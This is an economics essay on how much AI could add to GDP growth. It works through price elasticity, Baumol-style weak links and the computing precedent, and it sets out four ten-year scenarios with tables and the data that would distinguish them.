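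Software is an example of a small sector that contributes a lot to growth. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) cites its authors' own estimate that software-producing industries make up about 6% of the American nonfarm economy but account for more than 40% of the acceleration in its TFP growth since 2017. Producing and using software together accounted for about half of labour productivity growth.

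A large growth contribution can also exaggerate what AI adds. If AI companies hire engineers and rent buildings that other firms would have used, AI output rises and other output falls. GDP gains only if the same resources now produce more, and in a competitive market that appears as a lower price. By the logic of Hulten's theorem,

net effect on GDP growth ≈ AI's share × rate at which its price falls relative to other prices

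This leaves out any effect on research. It also assumes that the price index reflects what buyers gain, which is doubtful for indices based on benchmarks.

### How a falling price moves the share

Let ε be the price elasticity of demand for AI, meaning the percentage by which people buy more AI when its price falls by 1%. If the price falls at a certain rate, the quantity rises at ε times that rate. Spending is price times quantity, so

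growth of spending ≈ (ε − 1) × rate of price decline

If demand for AI also grows in line with the economy, the formula gives the growth of AI's share of GDP, with the price measured relative to other prices. For example, a 10% price cut leaves the share unchanged if ε is 1, raises it by about 5% if ε is 1.5, and lowers it by about 5% if ε is 0.5.

When prices fall as fast as AI's, small differences in ε soon lead to large differences in AI's share of GDP. Zhu's hedonic estimate is that AI prices fall by 40% a year, or 51 log points. At that rate, a share that starts at 0.8% would after ten years be 0.06% if ε is 0.5, still 0.8% if ε is 1, and about 10% if ε is 1.5.

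An ε below one also limits the total gain from cheaper AI. Each price cut applies to a smaller share of the economy than the last, and adding up the effects over all future years gives

total gain in output ≈ starting share / (1 − ε)

With a share of 0.8% and an ε of 0.5, output rises by 1.6% in total, whether the price falls by 10% a year or 90%. This is the weak-link argument in terms of prices, because ε is roughly the elasticity of substitution for an input with a small share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) traces the idea to the economist William Baumol, who observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP. Growth then depends on work that is essential but hard to improve.

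Nobody has a reliable estimate of ε for AI as a whole. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for inference, a 16-fold fall in price and a 2.4-fold rise in spending each year, imply an ε of about 1.3. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which the cost of a token halved during 2025 while token use grew by 450%, which implies about 2.5. Neither figure is a true elasticity, because some of the growth in use came from better models and new products, such as coding agents, rather than from lower prices.

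Token counts may also overstate growth in AI use, because answers have become longer. Korinek and McKelvey's price index adjusts for this with an Epoch AI estimate that answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year. If everyday answers lengthened as much, the 5.5-fold rise in tokens was only a 2.5-fold rise in the number of answers, and the price per answer rose by 10%. Bain's figures would then not show how customers respond to a price cut.

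### What happened to computing

Computing is the best precedent for a technology whose price collapsed while its share of the economy stayed small. Jones and Tonetti chart the share of value added in American private business that goes to computers as a return on capital. Over roughly four decades, that share stayed between about 3% and 4.5%. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

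Jones and Tonetti take the decline in computing's share since 2000 as evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one. The direction of the change supports them, but its size is surprisingly small. The share fell from 4.3% to 3.0% over 25 years, or 1.4 log points a year. If we assume, for illustration, that the relative price of computing fell by 20% a year, the implied elasticity is 0.94. With the same price decline and their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the share would have dropped below 0.1% if there had been no new uses for computers.

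Firms must therefore have kept finding new tasks for computers, which is also how automation works in Jones and Tonetti's model. Cheaper computing reduced spending on old uses, and spending on new uses almost made up for the drop. AI's share of GDP will depend on the same two effects, and it could rise for years while new uses are plentiful, then fall.

The precedent shows that a rapidly improving technology can remain a small share of GDP, but American growth did not speed up while this happened.

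### Four ten-year scenarios

The table below shows the author's calculations for four scenarios for the American economy. All four start in 2025, with AI at 0.8% of GDP. They assume that without AI, real GDP would grow by 2% a year and other prices would rise by 2%, so nominal GDP would grow by about 4%. The growth figures come from the formula for AI's net effect, and the third scenario adds an effect through research. The scenarios illustrate how the quantities fit together and have no probabilities attached.

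In the stable-share scenario, ε is exactly 1. In the spending-boom scenario, AI spending grows for four more years at 145% a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2024 and 2025, and then grows as fast as nominal GDP. In the faster-research scenario, AI is no bigger than in the stable-share scenario but does research for other industries. In the last scenario, benchmark scores improve ever faster, but the price of finished work that customers can use falls by only 10% a year. Each yearly entry gives AI's share of nominal GDP, then real GDP growth, both in per cent.

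| | Stable share | Spending boom | Faster research | Narrow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in AI's relative price | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Yearly growth of AI spending | 4% | 145%, then 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Yearly growth of research effort | 4% | 4% | 28% | 4% |
| Year 1 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 2 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 3.7 | 0.8 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 3 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 10.5 / 6.0 | 0.8 / 3.4 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
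| Year 4 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 5 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 4.3 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 4.8 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 7 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 5.4 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 8 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 5.9 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 9 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 6.4 | 0.8 / 2.1 |
| Year 10 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 24.6 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 2.1 |

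In three of the four scenarios AI's share is the same every year, while growth in year ten ranges from 2.1% to 6.9%.

In the stable-share case, growth depends heavily on how fast AI's price falls. If the price fell by Korinek and McKelvey's figure of 94% a year instead of 40%, growth would be about 4.3% instead of 2.4%, and AI would still be 0.8% of GDP. A faster fall in price is the most direct way for growth to speed up while AI stays a small share of GDP. But each 16-fold fall in the benchmark-adjusted price would have to be worth as much to buyers as the index implies, and the trials of AI at work give little reason to expect that.

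Korinek and McKelvey compare this situation to immiserizing growth, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's 1958 term for when a country produces more but its export prices fall so far that it gains little or nothing. Similarly, most of the benefit of the AI sector's growing output goes to its customers as lower prices.

### What must stop a spending boom

AI spending cannot grow by 145% a year for long. At that rate, it would reach about a quarter of GDP (roughly $9 trillion) after four years, 58% after five, and more than all of GDP after six. Spending growth therefore has to slow sharply at some point between the second year and the sixth.

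Demand for other goods and services would probably slow the rise in AI's share before it reached its arithmetic limit. For the share to go from 10.5% to 24.6% in the fourth year, real value added in the rest of the economy would have to fall by about 14%. People would have to accept less housing, food and medical care in exchange for more AI, unless AI also made those industries much more productive. If they refused, demand for AI would respond less to its price. With an ε of 0.5 from year four onwards, AI's share would drop back to about 5% by year ten, and growth would also fall to about 5%.

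The supply of chips and data centres is another limit. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) find that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose by 69% in 2025 to $381 billion. The companies' forecasts imply $755 billion for 2026, about twice as much, and the paper's estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion, a rise of 44%. All of these rates are well below 145%. Because data centres earn revenue for years, spending on AI services can grow faster than spending on equipment for a while, but not indefinitely.

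The leading AI companies are still growing faster than this scenario assumes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Two more years at that pace would take its annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion, close to what the five large technology companies together are investing in 2026. A single company can grow this fast by renting chips that others would have used, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast the sector is growing.

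Wachter and Wachter nevertheless consider a large AI sector likely. They argue that the technology companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match their investment, so the companies' expectations can be inferred from how much they invest. In their model, spending at the level planned for 2027 makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. That jump adds 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes AI 8% of the economy. The model also includes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two successive years, which could raise the added growth to as much as 58 points and AI's share to as much as 39%.

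These shares are far above Korinek and McKelvey's 0.8% partly because the definition is broader. The starting point counts all of the five companies' capital spending in 2022, including Amazon's warehouses. The method also assumes that investors are right. Telecommunications companies invested about 1.5% of GDP a year at the peak of the late-1990s boom, and much of that investment never earned the returns investors expected.

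The model also assumes that AI doesn't change productivity in the rest of the economy, so AI can raise growth only by becoming a large sector. This assumption excludes the faster-research scenario.

### A small AI sector that speeds up research

Research can break the link between AI's size and its effect. The faster-research scenario uses the research equation from growth economics with the returns of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' study implies. With g for the growth rate of technology and n for the growth rate of research effort, the equation gives

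yearly change in g = g × (n − g/0.32)

if doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas. The scenario starts with g at 1.2% a year and assumes that AI raises n from 3.75 to 25 log points a year (28%), so research effort grows 12-fold in a decade. Technology growth then climbs towards 8% a year but reaches only 5.5% by year ten, because each advance makes the next one harder.

After ten years, output is about 29% higher than it would have been at 2% growth, though AI is still 0.8% of GDP. After five years, output is about 7% higher. That is a bigger gain than in Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, and AI's share of GDP is only a tenth as large.

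The extra research would not have to cost much. If spending on AI stays a constant share of GDP and AI prices fall by 40% a year, the quantity of AI relative to GDP rises 165-fold in ten years, far more than the 12-fold increase in research effort. It is much less certain that the additional AI can produce discoveries. Laboratory work, clinical trials and prototype building are weak links in research, and more AI analysis does not shorten a two-year trial. If research effort grew by 10 log points a year instead of 25, GDP growth would reach only 3.2% in year ten.

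Some of AI's benefits might never appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that faster medical research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. GDP would include what patients paid for the treatments but not the value of the extra years.

### Better models without more output

The narrow-progress scenario is compatible with any rate of improvement in AI capabilities. METR's time horizon could double every two months without changing any figure in the column, as long as the progress was in tasks that computers can check and customers' work still depended on something else. A firm whose staff spend most of their time checking and correcting AI output gains little when the first draft costs less.

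This scenario could be hard to tell apart from the stable-share one in measured GDP. AI training counts as investment, so if statisticians used a benchmark-based deflator, training could add a few tenths of a percentage point to measured GDP growth, or more if the AI sector were larger, even though nobody was producing more of what customers wanted.

### When AI is priced against wages

All four scenarios assume that AI keeps getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey expect this could change once AI can do a wide range of jobs and buyers compare its price with wages instead of with the prices of other models. AI's price might then fall more slowly or even rise.

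The effect on AI's share can be very large without any change in the work it does. For AI that replaces labour, approximately,

AI's share of GDP = labour's share × fraction of work AI does × AI's price relative to the wage

AI's share of GDP doesn't show how much work AI does, because the share also depends on what that work costs. If labour's share of GDP would be 60% without AI, and AI does 10% of the work, then AI's share is 0.12% when its work costs 2% of the human wage. At 80% of the wage, it is 4.8%, or 40 times as much for the same work. If today's 0.8% were all spent on work that people would otherwise do, AI could be doing 1.3% of all work at the full human wage, 13% at a tenth of the wage, or the equivalent of the whole workforce's work at a seventy-fifth.

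AI companies would need some protection from competition to charge prices close to wages. If several companies can do the same job, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of computing. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wants business customers to pay only for completed work. Charging by the job makes the price easier to compare with a wage, but a rival can still offer the same job for less.

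Scarce chips could have the same effect even with strong competition. If AI could do far more human work than the available chips could run, companies would bid up chip rents until using AI for the least valuable job it still did cost about as much as hiring a person. Computer prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 because demand exceeded supply, and Korinek and McKelvey note that more expensive computing could make AI's growth more visible in nominal figures.

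But recent AI prices have mostly fallen. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80% and its mid-range model by 20%, but left its best model's price unchanged. The best models have since become cheaper too, though more slowly. Willison (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each 20% less than its predecessor. Roytburg reports that Anthropic still charges nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI on average, but that its advantage is shrinking.

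Some executives already compare spending on AI with wages. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suggested that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, according to Roytburg. The top 1% of companies in data from the payments firm Ramp spend about $86,000 a year per employee on AI. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that computing costs far more than the employees on his team, according to Fortune. These companies are unusual, and they mostly use AI to assist well-paid people instead of replacing them.

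If AI prices came to be based on wages, AI companies would keep money that customers now save. AI's share of GDP would rise, but GDP would grow faster only if AI also did more work. High prices could delay that growth by discouraging firms from using AI. Korinek and McKelvey expect faster growth after the switch to wage-based prices, but it would come from AI's ability to replace labour. The end of the price collapse would be a sign that AI had gained that ability.

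### Data that would separate the scenarios

AI's current share of GDP barely helps distinguish the scenarios, because they all start from the same value. The change in the share is more informative, but it can only distinguish the spending boom from the other three. If Korinek and McKelvey's method gives a figure near 2% of GDP for 2026, the first year of data would be consistent with the spending boom. A figure near 1% would fit the other three scenarios equally well. The next table lists what else would differ between the scenarios.

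| Data | Stable share | Spending boom | Faster research | Narrow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Flat | More than doubles each year | Flat | Flat |
| Price of finished, usable AI work | Falls fast | Falls fast | Falls fast | Falls slowly |
| Productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily | Slightly higher | Much higher | Higher | Unchanged |
| Productivity growth in other industries | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher after a delay | Unchanged |
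| Research results per dollar outside AI | On trend | On trend | Rise first | On trend |

Spending data come out soonest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) finds that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Token use had to rise about 69% to keep spending constant. Ramp finds that token use has grown but doubts it has grown enough to offset the lower price. Among the top 1% of firms, which Roytburg says provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% in August.

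The fall in August is a warning sign for the spending boom, but one month of data is weak evidence. Many engineers take holidays in August, and late transactions had already led Ramp to raise its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000. An equally large revision for August would shrink the fall to less than 3%. The 41% also reflects customers switching to cheaper models, not just price cuts. The most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September.

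Official surveys will be slower but cover more ordinary firms. In March, the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked companies how much they had spent on AI in 2025 and planned to spend in 2026, including hardware, training and technical staff, and found a clear increase. It also asked how AI would affect their hiring of workers with and without degrees. If the bank repeats the questions every year, the answers could show whether companies are spending on AI instead of wages or on top of them.

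Bontadini and colleagues recommend two other statistics, the income that goes to AI capital and the rental price of that capital. They relate them with a version of the share formula that uses wages as the benchmark. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour,

growth of (AI capital's share / labour's share) = (σ − 1) × growth of (wage / AI's rental price)

If AI gets cheaper relative to wages and its share of income rises relative to labour's, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (σ) is above one, and firms can readily replace people with AI. If AI's share falls relative to labour's instead, σ is below one. At first, the observed change understates the long-run response, because firms have to reorganise before they can use the cheaper AI.

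Current statistics distort both numbers. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, statisticians treat the payment as an intermediate purchase, so the income appears in the software industry and not in the industry that uses the AI. Official price indices miss part of the improvement in AI's quality. A few developers of leading models also make most of the investment, so a rise in AI's share of income may mostly reflect those companies rather than the rest of the economy.

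None of these spending and price data would reveal the faster-research scenario. It would first appear in measures such as the gain in crop yields or chip performance per researcher, which Bloom and colleagues used to show that ideas were getting harder to find. Productivity would then grow faster, including in industries that buy little AI. By year three, GDP growth would be 3.4% in that scenario and 2.1% with narrow progress. A gap of 1.3 percentage points is large if it lasts, but BEA revised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points within a month, so it would take several years of data to be confident that growth had changed.
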